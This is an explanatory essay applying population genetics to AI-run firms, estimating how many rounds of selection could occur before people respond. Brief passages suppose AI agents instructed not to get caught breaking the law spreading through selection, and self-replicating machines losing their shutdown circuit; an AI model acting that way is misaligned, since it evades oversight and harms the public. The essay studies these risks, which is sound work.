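# Generation times of AI-run organizations and how many rounds of selection could pass before people respond

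## Generations and selection rounds in organizations

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) make most of the decisions and do most of the work, even if a person owns it or signs on its behalf. Because most of the firm is software, its owner could in principle copy its agents, instructions and records in an afternoon and start a second business that works the same way. Owners of human firms cannot do this. For example, a restaurateur who opens a second branch has to hire and train new cooks, who may never cook like those at the first.

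When members of a population multiply by copying, the types that multiply fastest take over, and copying errors keep producing new types. Among firms, this process could spread traits that nobody chose. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines companies that tell their AI agents never to break the law, and less scrupulous ones that tell theirs not to get caught. Agents given the second instruction have more options, so they should earn more on average. If owners and competitors copy whatever earns most, that instruction spreads.

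How far selection among firms could go before people notice and act depends partly on how many generations of firms fit into two periods. The first is the transition, the years in which AI takes over most of the running of organizations. The second is the response delay, the shorter time from a harmful change in a population of firms to effective human action against it. Selection could build up a trait within either period only if the period contains enough generations.

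### The three conditions

*The Units of Selection*, by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), gives the usual conditions for natural selection: individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect success. While all three conditions hold, the population changes. None of these conditions requires genes, and Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would do as well as the biological kind. They also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection among firms can therefore occur without bankruptcies, as long as some kinds of firm multiply faster than others.

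Human firms differ in almost everything, so they easily meet the condition that selection needs variation, but it is less certain that AI-run firms will. If thousands of them run on the same two or three models, they will differ mainly in their instructions, tools and budgets, and selection can act only on those differences. Hendrycks still expects plenty of variety, because users will adapt their agents to different tasks.

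Some firms grow and others fail, and economists have long measured how often firms open and close. But for selection to act on firms, their success must also be linked to a trait they can pass on. A café that prospers because a railway station opened next door can't pass on that advantage.

Human firms are poor at passing on the traits that make them succeed. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) treats the firm as the entity that interacts with the market and its routines as what it passes on. A routine is a capacity that a group holds jointly, such as a hospital ward's way of handing over patients at the end of a shift, and it persists when not in use. Routines spread between firms when employees change jobs, consultants carry a method from one client to the next, or managers imitate a rival. Hodgson and Knudsen rate routines well below genes in copying fidelity, which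 for a firm means the probability that a copy keeps the traits that made the original succeed. They also think organizations probably imitate one another less well than people do, since people had millions of years to evolve the ability and complex organizations are very recent. Successful transfers tend to combine written instructions with a lot of personal example and advice.

Selection can work even when copying is poor. Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that offspring need only be more like their parents than like randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. Biologists define heritability as the share of the differences among individuals that passes to their offspring, and the same measure works for firms and their copies. When heritability is low, a round of selection has less effect.

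AI might change this condition more than the other two. Schönfeldt (2026) argues in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that most organizations do not regularly form lineages of parents and offspring because training people and transferring a structure cost too much, and that AI agents could soon make copying an organization easy. This theory is preliminary and has no data to support it. Copying would also still have a slow step wherever the new firm needs people, because someone has to hire and train them.

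### A hundred shops

Counting generations requires choosing a unit. The unit is whatever an owner founds, copies and closes as a whole, which may be a firm, a branch, or a team with its own budget and results. The choice greatly affects the count. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) mentions headquarters that use a template to produce large numbers of outlets. A chain like that could be fifty years old and still in its first generation as a firm, while its outlets are in their tenth.

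Generation time is the average time from a unit's founding to the founding of its copies. A selection round is one cycle in which units get different results, the more successful ones gain copies, and others close. Turnover is the rate at which units enter and leave a population, whether or not the new ones are copies of older ones. Turnover is far easier to observe than the other two and easy to mistake for them.

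In a town of 100 shops where 10 close and 10 open each year, turnover is 10% a year, and a decade brings as many openings as there are shops. If the new shops are started independently, none descends from another, so the decade contains no new generation and whatever the survivors do right isn't passed on. The town has generations only if new shops copy survivors. When closures are random and every survivor is equally likely to be copied, the average time between a shop's founding and the founding of its copies is ten years, even though new copies open every year.

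If half the shops stay open late, and this is so profitable that all ten closures fall on the other half, then without replacements 50 of the remaining 90 shops, or 55.6%, stay open late. After five such years the early closers are all gone, and the process stops because the remaining shops no longer differ in this respect. Hodgson and Knudsen call this subset selection, and bankruptcy is their standard example. They contrast it with generative selection, in which survivors leave imperfect copies, the imperfections supply new variation, and the process can continue indefinitely. *The role of selection processes in organizational evolution* (Knudsen, 2019) found in simulations that the distinction had important consequences for a population's fitness and productivity. Neither kind guarantees improvement, since a dictator who shuts down the most efficient firms is also practising selection.

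An equation by George Price, which Hodgson and Knudsen use to define selection, splits what one round achieves into two parts:

w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

Here z is the trait, 1 for a shop that opens late and 0 for one that does not, and w is the number of shops that trace back to a given shop a year later, including itself if it survives. A bar marks an average over all the shops, Δ is a change, Cov is the covariance and E is the mean. The first term on the right is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of anything else that changes the trait during the year, such as bad copying or learning. If the ten replacements are perfect copies of survivors picked at random, the share of late openers rises from 50% to 55.6%, all of it from the first term. If one in five copies of a late-opening shop loses the habit, the second term subtracts 1.1 points, and the share rises by 4.4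 points instead of 5.6.

One type can spread faster than another simply because its generation time is shorter. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that both reproduce by splitting in two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, so by a simple count of offspring neither type is fitter. Yet ten days after starting with one individual each, there are 1,024 of the fast type and 32 of the slow one. In the same way, a design for an AI-run firm would spread faster if owners could copy it sooner, even if each firm built on it earned no more than its rivals. Godfrey-Smith also cautions that where births overlap, as they do among humans, "generation" describes individuals and their parents but has no meaning for the population as a whole. Firms overlap too, so any single figure for their generation time is an average.

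### Building on earlier gains

A shift from 50% to 55.6% late-opening shops only makes a trait the town already had more common. Cumulative adaptation, in which improvements build up over many rounds that each start from what survived the last, could produce traits that no firm had at the start.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur 2026) illustrates the difference with Richard Dawkins's example of a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second should expect to wait about 10²⁵ years for one particular phrase. If each correct letter stays put, the wait is about ten minutes. Making more random tries helps very little. A billion tries should find a sequence of about 6 letters, and a billion people making a billion tries each should find one of only about 12. The town whose new shops all belong to strangers is like the random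 spinner, because any number of shops can open without building on its earlier successes.

In the lock example, the letters that stay in place correspond to inheritance. If settled wheels slip too often, gains are lost as fast as they arrive and the search becomes effectively random again. Arthur calls the critical rate of slipping the error threshold. For firms, this means that below some level of copying fidelity, extra rounds of selection add nothing. Arthur also distinguishes cumulative selection from a sieve. Gravel that falls through finer and finer meshes seems to improve step by step, but the last mesh alone would have given the same result. Closing shops without copying any of them works like a sieve in this way.

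Under Arthur's recipe, a single thing can adapt without a population or reproduction if its features vary, some of its states last longer than others, and it does not lose its gains too fast. A firm that revised its procedures every night and kept what worked could therefore adapt a good deal without founding or closing anything, and a count of firm generations would miss that learning. Because this kind of adaptation differs from selection among firms, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models lineages with fixed behavior separately from its other mechanisms of adaptation.

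### Two claims about speed

Hendrycks makes the boldest claim about tempo, arguing that evolution depends on the number of generations and not the time they take, and that several AI generations could fit into a matter of minutes and millions or billions into a human lifetime. The first point is sound as far as it goes, since the standard models of selection count generations and not years. The figure of minutes is less well supported. It appears in a story that Hendrycks labels hypothetical, and it rests on how fast a program could change its own code, which Hendrycks puts at up to hundreds or thousands of modifications per hour. A round of selection also requires telling the better versions from the worse and copying the better ones. If the test is whether a business makes money, the round must last long enough for customers to come back and bills to fall due. Hendrycks's own example from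 the software industry is much slower. Web browsers receive patches weekly, change substantially from year to year, and took a few decades to reach their present form. The argument also concerns AI agents in general, and firms appear mainly as competitors that deploy agents and copy one another's designs.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applies the idea directly to firms. Patel starts from the essayist Gwern Branwen's question of why exceptional corporations have not cloned themselves and taken over every market. Branwen's answer is that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. AI agents can be, so Patel expects owners to replicate whole proven teams, with their skills and working relationships intact, and to set them on a thousand projects at once. Such firms would be "selected-for at unprecedented speed". Patel is 25% confident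 in the overall picture.

The essay assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can do and can be copied almost perfectly. It also assumes that profit and loss will remain the outside test of a firm's internal plans, though Patel concedes that market feedback is slower than planning inside the firm. If selection depends on market results, a firm's generation time can be no shorter than the time those results take to arrive, however fast the copying is. Other parts of the essay suggest weaker selection among firms. Patel thinks firms will probably become much larger, which would leave fewer of them to compare, and describes copies that constantly merge what they have learned back into a central AI, which would reduce the differences between them. Selection might then move inside the firm and act on departments, and Patel does raise the possibility of giving departments more capital and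 computing power according to their results.

Neither author measures a generation time, copying fidelity, or the strength of selection on any trait. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems will evolve outside human control at all. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), which reports an experiment on the question, describes the existing warnings as largely abstract.

### Rounds available

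The basic calculation is a division:

rounds available = length of the period ÷ generation time

A five-year transition allows one round of selection if owners copy their firms on average five years after founding them. A generation time of one month allows 60 rounds, and one of ten minutes allows about 263,000. In those five years, the town with 100 shops goes through half a round, although 50 shops close and 50 open.

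A large number of rounds is only an upper limit on the opportunity for selection. One reason is evaluation time, which is how long a unit must run before its results distinguish a good design from luck. An owner who copies the best-looking of a hundred firms after one week is mostly copying luck, and 260 weekly rounds of this may achieve less than five yearly ones. Low copying fidelity can also cancel the gains, for the reason Arthur gives.

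Even with reliable tests and faithful copies, the number of rounds needed varies greatly with the growth advantage (how much faster one type multiplies than another per round) and with how rare the favored type is at the start. Lewontin cites evening primroses in which one kind of pollen outperforms another by 2.7 to 1, a rate at which the weaker type becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. In a model of competing AI types from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the median time for the population to come close to the fastest-growing type ranges from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. Sixty monthly rounds would be more than enough for the pollen, but at most a tenth of the median number needed in the AI model.

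## How many rounds selection needs in theory

Population genetics has formulas for how quickly a favored type takes over, and they apply to anything that multiplies by copying, including firms. The simplest formula assumes perfect copying and a population so large that chance averages out. It usually underestimates the number of rounds needed, because real copies contain errors, real populations are small, and several traits may have to change at once.

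### The spread of a better design

Suppose 1,000 AI-run firms sell the same service and one of them runs on a better design. Owners copy that design more often than the others, so in each selection round its numbers grow 10% faster than theirs. If p is the design's share of all firms, the ratio p/(1−p) compares the firms that have it with the firms that lack it. Each round multiplies this ratio by 1 + s, where s is the growth advantage, here 0.1. Taking logarithms and solving for the number of rounds gives:

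rounds = change in ln(p/(1−p)) ÷ ln(1 + s)

The ratio starts at 1 to 999, and its natural logarithm is −6.91. When half the firms have the design, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. Reaching half therefore takes 6.91 ÷ 0.0953, or about 72 rounds. Going from half to 99.9% takes another 72, because the curve is symmetrical.

| Growth advantage per round | Rounds from 1 in 1,000 to half | Rounds from 1 in 1,000 to 99.9% | Time to half at one round a month |
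|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 694 | 1,388 | 58 years |
| 10% | 72 | 145 | 6 years |
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 10 months |

The same formula gives Lewontin's figure for the evening primroses, since ln 10 ÷ ln 2.7 is 2.3 generations. The size of the advantage matters much more than how rare the design is at first. Starting from one firm in a million instead of one in 1,000 only doubles the rounds needed to reach half of all firms, while cutting the advantage from 10% to 1% multiplies them by almost ten.

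By the same formula, a design needs an advantage of about 12% a round to go from one firm in 1,000 to half of them in 60 monthly rounds. It would have to multiply four times as fast as other designs to do the same in five yearly rounds.

Most of the rounds pass before anyone looking at market shares would notice much. Arthur gives the change in share per round as roughly s·p·(1−p), so a design with a tiny share p grows by a tiny amount. With a 10% advantage, the design gains a hundredth of a percentage point in the first round and 2.4 points in a round near the middle. It needs 24 rounds to reach 1% of firms, 25 more to reach 10%, and another 23 to reach half.

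All of this assumes that s stays constant. A firm that does well by serving customers its rivals overlook will lose that advantage as copies of it compete for the same customers, and the spread will then slow or stop partway.

A complex trait may need many such spreads, one after another. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that corporations do not evolve the way organisms do. He writes that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, after which a second gene that depends on the first can follow. (The formula above gives 779 for a spread from one individual in 100,000 to all but one.) Ten improvements that each depend on the last would take ten times as long.

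Improvements also have to appear before they can spread, and whether they depend on one another matters here too. In Arthur's model of a combination lock with 23 wheels, settling the letters from left to right takes 576 spins on average. If correct letters can settle in any order, fewer than 100 spins are enough.

### Traits that vary by degree

Many traits are not simply present or absent. Firms might differ in how much risk their agents take, for example, with most near the average and a few far from it. For traits like this, animal and plant breeders use the breeder's equation:

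response = heritability × selection differential

The response is the change in the population's average trait value from one round to the next. The selection differential is the gap between the average of the firms chosen for copying and the average of all firms. If the trait follows a bell curve and owners copy only the best fifth of firms, the selection differential is 1.40 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.3, the response is 0.3 × 1.40 = 0.42 standard deviations per round.

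The Price equation, which split the change among the late-opening shops into selection and copying change, accounts for the rest. Harris (2026) derives it in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* with both terms divided by average success. In that form, the selection term in the example is the selection differential, +1.40. Copies lose 70% of their parents' difference from the average, so the copying term is −0.98 and the total change is 0.42. The breeder's equation is therefore the Price equation for copies that return part of the way to the average.

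The selection term is a covariance, which equals a regression coefficient times a variance (Frank 2014, *The inductive theory of natural selection*). The coefficient measures how strongly success depends on the trait, and the variance measures how much firms differ in it. If either is close to zero, selection has little effect.

When the trait is success itself, the coefficient is 1, so with perfect copying, average success rises each round by its variance divided by its mean. Harris derives this result as a version of a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. If firms leave an average of one successor each, with a standard deviation of 0.1, average success grows by 1% a round.

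The second term of the Price equation counts only copying that actually happens. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) imagines very sick individuals who would pass on a badly altered trait if they reproduced, but who never do, so the equation gives them no weight. Likewise, an estimate of how much firms change when they are copied would have to be based on the firms that owners copy, rather than on a test of how well the average firm can be duplicated.

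Ten rounds of selection should bring less than ten times the first round's response of 0.42 standard deviations, because selection uses up the differences it works on. If copying adds no new variation, the response in this example falls to about 0.33 in the second round and about 0.28 in the third. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) points out that a breeder who selects too hard gets a bigger response at once but a smaller one in the long run, because diversity disappears sooner.

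The other reason is that imperfect copies of an AI-run firm might slide back toward a fixed default, such as the ordinary behavior of the model that all the firms use. The breeder's equation assumes that they slide back toward the population's current average, which rises as selection proceeds. With a fixed default, the average in the example can't rise more than 0.6 standard deviations above it, because at that height each round's copying loses exactly what selection gains. The population reaches 99% of that limit in four rounds, and hundreds more would add almost nothing. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes the general case, in which improvement by selection balances decay in transmission. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a human corporation's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, no more than four generations'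 worth of selection can accumulate.

### Chance among a small number of firms

In a small population, chance can move a design's share more than selection does. Suppose 100 firms are split evenly between two designs, and each round fills 100 places with copies of firms picked at random. Chance alone will typically move a design's share by about 5 percentage points a round, while a 1% growth advantage moves it by a quarter of a percentage point.

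Selection favors the same design every round, so its effects add up and can outweigh chance given enough time. If a design has an advantage of s per round, selection needs on the order of 1/s rounds to change the balance noticeably. Chance alone needs on the order of N rounds to make one design take over a population of N firms. Advantages below roughly 1/N therefore hardly matter, because chance settles the outcome before selection has a noticeable effect. This limit is about 1% a round among 100 firms and about 0.01% among 10,000. In the model that Hledík and colleagues use, selection's influence on which type prevails likewise increases most steeply where N × s is about 1.

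A design that begins in a single firm is less likely to take over than the spread formula suggests. The standard expression for its chance of taking over the whole population is (1 − e^(−2s)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2Ns)). Among 100 firms, a design with no advantage takes over 1% of the time. An advantage of 0.1% raises the chance to 1.1%, an advantage of 1% to 2.3%, and an advantage of 10% to 18%. So even a design with a 10% advantage per round dies out more than four times in five, usually while only a few firms have it. The 72 rounds calculated above apply only if it survives. If owners keep coming up with the same design independently, it will eventually take over, but the wait adds to the rounds needed.

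The N in these formulas is the number of units that succeed or fail independently. If ten owners each run 100 firms and always install the same design in all of their own, N is 10 rather than 1,000, and chance can overwhelm an advantage of several percent.

### Errors in copying

A design can also disappear because owners fail to copy it correctly, even if it beats all its rivals. Let Q be the fraction of copies that are correct, and W the number of copies a firm with the design gets, on average, for each copy another firm gets. While the design is rare, each round multiplies its share by Q × W, so the share shrinks if Q × W is below 1.

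Fidelity falls quickly when a design has many parts that all have to be right. If a firm's success depends on 50 parts and each has a 99% chance of being copied correctly, the chance of copying all of them correctly is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605. To persist, the design then needs W above 1.65, which means 65% more copies than its rivals. If each part's chance is 99.9%, it needs only 5% more.

Even for designs that clear the threshold, copying errors slow their spread and limit the share of firms they reach. With W = 2 and perfect copying, a design goes from one firm in 1,000 to a tenth of all firms in 7 rounds. With a fidelity of 0.605, this takes 28 rounds, and the design's share never passes 21% because by then its faulty copies spread as fast as its good ones. This calculation is pessimistic, since it assumes that a single error destroys the whole advantage and that nobody repairs faulty copies.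 The losses are smaller if errors do only partial damage.

The error rate that selection can tolerate is inversely proportional to the number of parts. With W = 2 and a 1% error rate per part, the limit is about 69 parts. Arthur's lock has a similar limit. When the letters of an L-letter phrase must settle in order, settled wheels can slip at a rate of at most about 1 in L.

Yudkowsky notes that DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. This accuracy lets genes build on one another for millions of generations. Computer files copy at least as accurately, so an AI-run firm would be more likely to lose what its files don't contain, such as a supplier's goodwill or the habits of its human staff.

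Poor copying also changes which designs win. A design that works very well when every setting is exact may lose to one that works fairly well across a wide range of settings. Harris describes this effect, known as the survival of the flattest, which experiments with viruses have confirmed. In Harris's formula for two settings, a finely tuned design keeps 61% of its peak growth if typical copying errors are half as wide as its range of good settings. With the same copying errors, a tolerant design whose range is five times as wide keeps 90%. The finely tuned design wins only if its peak growth is at least 48% higher. Owners who copy carelessly would therefore tend to end up with tolerant designs.

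### How much information a round supplies

Each round of selection can add only a limited amount of information to a design. Keeping one firm in k adds at most log₂ k bits, where a bit is the information needed to settle one yes-or-no question. The limit is 1 bit for keeping half the firms, 2.3 for keeping the best fifth, and 10 for keeping only the best in a thousand. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) gives the example of a species that gains one bit by going from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed. Worden also supposes that a more complicated trait, such as an organ for detecting electric fields, might require 40 bits. A firm design that required 40 bits would take at least 40 rounds if owners kept half the firms each time, and at least 18 if they kept the best fifth.

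The geneticist Motoo Kimura started this line of work with *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He found that information accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. His preferred value for that loss gives a rate of about 0.29 bits a generation. He estimated that animals have gained around 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

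On Kimura's measure, a type that starts at share p and takes over completely creates log₂(1/p) bits. A design that spreads from one firm in 1,000 to all of them creates about 10 bits, one for each doubling. With a 1% advantage, those 10 bits take more than a thousand rounds, so weak selection creates information far more slowly than the limit allows. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects to measuring information by how frequencies happened to change. By this measure, the same design would count as 10 bits if it started in one firm in 1,000 and 1 bit if it started in half of them.

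Researchers disagree about how general the limit is. Worden puts it at log₂(n/2) bits a generation for a species in which each couple has n offspring, which is 3 bits for 16 offspring. Worden argues that sexual reproduction doesn't change this limit, but the physicist David MacKay concluded in 1999 that it raises the limit a great deal. In MacKay's model, which Worden describes in order to dispute it, an individual's fitness is the number of good bits among the G bits of its genome. Each generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. If parents' genomes don't mix, the population gains about one bit a generation. Mixing keeps the children's fitness varying by about √G bits, so removing the less fit half raises the average by about that much each generation. For a genome of 100 million bits, the gain would be on the order of 10,000 bits a generation.

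Worden objects that fitness doesn't add up like that. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, however good the others are, and an eye or a brain works only if its parts fit together. This seems right for tightly connected designs, but Worden concedes that the 1995 argument for the stricter limit was not a rigorous proof.

The disagreement matters for firms because owners could also mix designs, taking the pricing rules of one and the customer service of another. A population of firms could gain much more than log₂ k bits in a round if those parts contribute to profit more or less separately, but MacKay's result can't be used to estimate the gain if they work only in combination.

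Hledík and colleagues have since proved a broader limit. They measure the amount of selection in a round by how unequally individuals contribute to the next generation. Keeping one in k counts as exactly log₂ k units. The information gained, in bits, can be as much as this amount multiplied by the size of the population, so 100 firms of which owners keep half could in principle gain 100 bits rather than one. Earlier authors found stricter limits because their models left out chance. Only weak selection comes near the new limit. When selection is so strong that a favored type takes over at once, the gain falls to one bit per unit of selection. An owner who picks a few clear winners and discards the rest is much closer to this case.

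Some selection is also needed to repair damage. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, another essay from 2007, Yudkowsky calls it a truism among biologists that most selection goes into preserving what a genome already contains. Preservation can take little selection, though. When Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 weakly selected genes that mixed freely, preserving 88 bits took only 0.0012 bits of selection a generation.

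In most businesses, however, selection contributes very little to the design. Yudkowsky observes that people devise intelligent changes worth a thousand bits of information at once, and that learning whether the company went bankrupt adds a few more. AI agents that redesign their own firms would also make such changes, and models that include this kind of learning need different mathematics.

A few bits may be enough to do harm, though. A reader's comment beneath Yudkowsky's essay describes self-replicating machines that stop multiplying when a separate circuit shuts them off. If one machine's descendants lack a working circuit, they could take over in a single step of selection, with no new complexity. Hendrycks's example of agents told not to get caught is similar, because somebody writes the one-sentence instruction and selection only has to make it common. The spread formula gives the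 number of rounds this takes, and the 40-bit calculation doesn't apply.

### Changing many traits at once

If one firm in 1,000 keeps unusually good accounts, one in 1,000 negotiates unusually well, and the two traits are independent, only about one in a million does both. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane saw in 1957 that this limits how fast a species can change in many respects at once. A breeder who selects for every good quality together has too few animals left to breed from.

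*Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) reconstructs Haldane's argument and the mistakes in it. Haldane counted selective deaths, which are deaths that happen because an individual lacks the favored trait. Missed offspring also count, so for firms the total includes closures and the copies that owners would have made of a better firm. In the simplest case, replacing one trait with another takes −ln(p₀) selective deaths per member of the population, where p₀ is the new trait's starting share. For a trait that begins in one of 1,000 firms, that comes to about 6,900 closures or missed copies. The total hardly depends on the size of the advantage, because a smaller advantage causes fewer selective deaths in each round but needs proportionally more rounds.

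A population can afford only so many of these deaths. If each unit can produce k copies a round, the minimum average gap between one completed replacement and the next is:

rounds per trait = −ln(p₀) ÷ ln(k)

For a gene that starts at one in 10,000 in a species where k is 1.1, the gap is 97 generations. If firms can double in number every round and each trait starts at one in 1,000, the gap is 10 rounds, so twenty independent traits would take at least 200 rounds. Failures unrelated to the traits use up part of the surplus. If 40% of new firms close through bad luck, k falls from 2 to 1.2, and the twenty traits take about 760 rounds.

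Haldane's own estimate was much higher, at 300 generations per gene. It relied on a comparison with an ideal individual carrying every favorable gene, who almost certainly doesn't exist. Warren Ewens removed this flaw in 1970 and got about 20 generations for genes with a 1% advantage. The formula with k also avoids the flaw, but most discussions kept Haldane's guess that no more than 10% of deaths could be selective.

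Matheson and colleagues tested that guess with data on 517 genetic types of thale cress, a small weed, grown under eight combinations of place, watering and crowding. The share of deaths that were selective ranged from 8.5% to 95%. The plants grew in experimental plots, so the figures may be lower in nature, but the 10% cap is not a general rule. They also show that no single formula gives the speed limit when selection acts at several stages of life.

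For AI-run firms, k could be large. An owner who starts a thousand trial firms and keeps one could replace a trait in a single round. The supply of customers and capital would probably limit k, since a thousand new firms can't all find a market at once.

Copying whole firms is another way around the limit. If one firm happens to have all twenty traits, its copies will have them too, and ten doublings spread the full set through 1,000 firms. But the copies also inherit everything else about that firm. A habit of misleading customers would spread as quickly as good accounting, even if it contributed nothing to the firm's success. Selection could separate the two only if some copies lost one and kept the other.

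### Faster rounds, noisier results

Owners who judge firms sooner get more rounds but copy more luck, and the breeder's equation shows how these effects combine.

Suppose a firm's measured result is its true quality plus random noise that averages out as the firm runs longer. Let τ be the running time at which noise and true quality contribute equally to the variance in measured results across firms. After running time T, true quality accounts for a share T/(T + τ) of that variance. With perfect copying, this share is the heritability of the measured result.

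The selection differential pulls the other way, because noisy results are more spread out. It equals i·σ·√((T + τ)/T), where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and i describes how strict the choice is (1.40 for keeping the best fifth). Multiplying the two gives a response per round of i·σ·√(T/(T + τ)). A period of length P holds P/T rounds, so:

total response = i · σ · P ÷ √(T(T + τ))

If τ is 90 days, shortening each trial from 90 days to 0.9 days gives 100 times as many rounds, but each round produces 14% as much response, so the total response is about 14 times larger. When trials are already much shorter than τ, an owner has to cut their length to a quarter to double the total response.

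| Running time | Rounds in a fixed period | Response per round | Total response | Total if each round also needs 10 days of setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 days | 10 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 days | 100 | 0.14 | 14 | 1.3 |

(All figures are relative to the 90-day row, and the rounds leave out setup time.)

According to the formula, shorter rounds are always better, though each further cut helps less. This no longer holds if a round includes time that no one can shorten, such as registering a company or opening a bank account. With ten days of setup per round, the best trial length is about 8.4 days, and trials shorter than a day do little better than 90-day trials.

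Very short rounds can also stop selection from working, because the limits set by chance and copying errors apply to each round separately. For example, a design might have a 5% advantage per round when trials last 90 days. Cutting trials to 0.9 days allows a hundred times as many rounds, but noise reduces the advantage to about 0.7% per round. Among 100 firms, this is below the 1% at which selection begins to overcome chance. If a copy is faithful 99% of the time, the product of fidelity and relative success also falls from 1.04 to 0.997, so a design that was spreading starts to die out.

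The formula treats the error in a short trial as random noise that more trials can average away, but some errors remain however many trials are run. A firm that attracts customers with prices it can't sustain will look excellent after one day and terrible after 90 days. If owners judge firms by their first day, extra rounds of selection will spread that firm's design faster.

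## Models of AI populations that learn, redesign themselves or answer to people

Population genetics formulas assume that a design changes only by accident between a firm's founding and its copying. An AI-run firm might revise its procedures every night and pass the improved version on to its copies, or test several new versions of itself and keep the best. Its owner might also refuse to copy it, however well it does. Three theoretical papers from 2026 add these possibilities to the standard theory. Two of them give numbers of rounds of selection, ranging from about two to more than 2,000.

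Farmer and Belin argued in 1991 that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could shift from people to the organisms. Evolution would then be far faster than in biology, because the organisms would pass on what they had learned and new features would come from design instead of random change. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, quantifies that prediction.

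### Fixed behavior, learning and search

In the model, every member of a population picks one of two actions each generation, and only one lets it reproduce. An example would be AI-run shops that must stock either umbrellas or sunscreen before they know the weather. Shops with the right stock all leave the same number of copies, and the others close. Since the weather is the same for everyone, a lineage of shops that all stock umbrellas dies out in the first dry season. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run stocks umbrellas in a share of its shops equal to the chance of rain. If rain has a 60% chance, 60% of its shops stock umbrellas and the rest stock sunscreen.

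Growth regret is the growth that a lineage gives up by dividing its bets differently. If p is the chance that the first action pays off and f is the share of the lineage that chooses it, then:

growth regret = p · ln(p/f) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when f equals p. Near that point it rises with the square of the error, so a lineage that is twice as far off loses about four times as much growth.

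Lo and Zhao then change the odds permanently, from 40% to 60%. One member in 10,000 already behaves correctly for the new odds, and everyone else still behaves correctly for the old ones. The majority's growth regret is 0.081, which means that the rare lineage grows about 8% faster per generation. The population can recover in three ways:

- Selection alone (Darwinian evolution in the paper). Nobody's behavior changes, and the better lineage gradually replaces the other.
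- Inherited learning (Lamarckian). Each generation of the old lineage also closes 10% of the remaining gap to the right behavior and passes this improvement on.
- Search (agent-directed). The old lineage first creates one or more variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before.

The table gives the average number of generations each needs, from 200,000 simulated histories.

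| Growth regret remaining | Selection alone | Inherited learning | Search, 1 variant | Search, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Simple arithmetic comes close to the figures for 1%. Because regret rises with the square of the error, cutting regret to 1% means cutting the error to a tenth. A lineage that closes 10% of its gap each generation needs 22 generations to do this, since 0.9²² is about 0.1. Under selection alone, the population's average error falls to a tenth only when the better lineage makes up about 90% of the population. By the spread formula, that takes 141 generations, and 114 of them pass before the better lineage reaches half.

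The rarity of the right behavior therefore delays only selection. Selection alone needs about 28 more generations each time the better lineage starts out ten times rarer. If nobody has the right behavior at the start, selection never succeeds, because the model leaves out mutation. Learners improve without being replaced, so the time they need has an upper limit however rare the right behavior is.

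But very slow learning can be worse than none. A population that closes only 1% of the gap per generation takes 223 generations to cut its regret to 1%, compared with 145 for selection alone. The majority's slow improvement shrinks the rare lineage's growth advantage before that lineage can take over, while the majority itself still takes a long time to reach the target. Learning has to close roughly 1.5% of the gap per generation to beat selection in this example. Firms that learned a little from their more successful rivals each year could weaken selection in the same way.

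Each additional variant helps less than the one before, because no variant can close more than half of the gap. The time falls from 6.2 generations with one variant to 4.1 with five and about 3.7 with twenty. Extra variants may make each generation longer. If the agent tests them one after another and each adds 5% to the length of a generation, five variants give the fastest progress in calendar time. If testing a variant took as long as the rest of the generation, which is more plausible for a whole business, a single variant would be fastest.

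The figure of 6.2 generations depends on the generous assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always recognizes the best one. Many redesigns of a real business make it worse, and an owner may need months to find out which ones did.

### A wrong target

If the evaluator rewards the wrong behavior, search moves the population toward it as quickly as it would toward the right one. Suppose the right value is 0.60 but the evaluator rewards behavior close to 0.55. The searching lineage approaches 0.55, and its scores keep improving. Creating more variants gets it to 0.55 sooner but no closer to 0.60.

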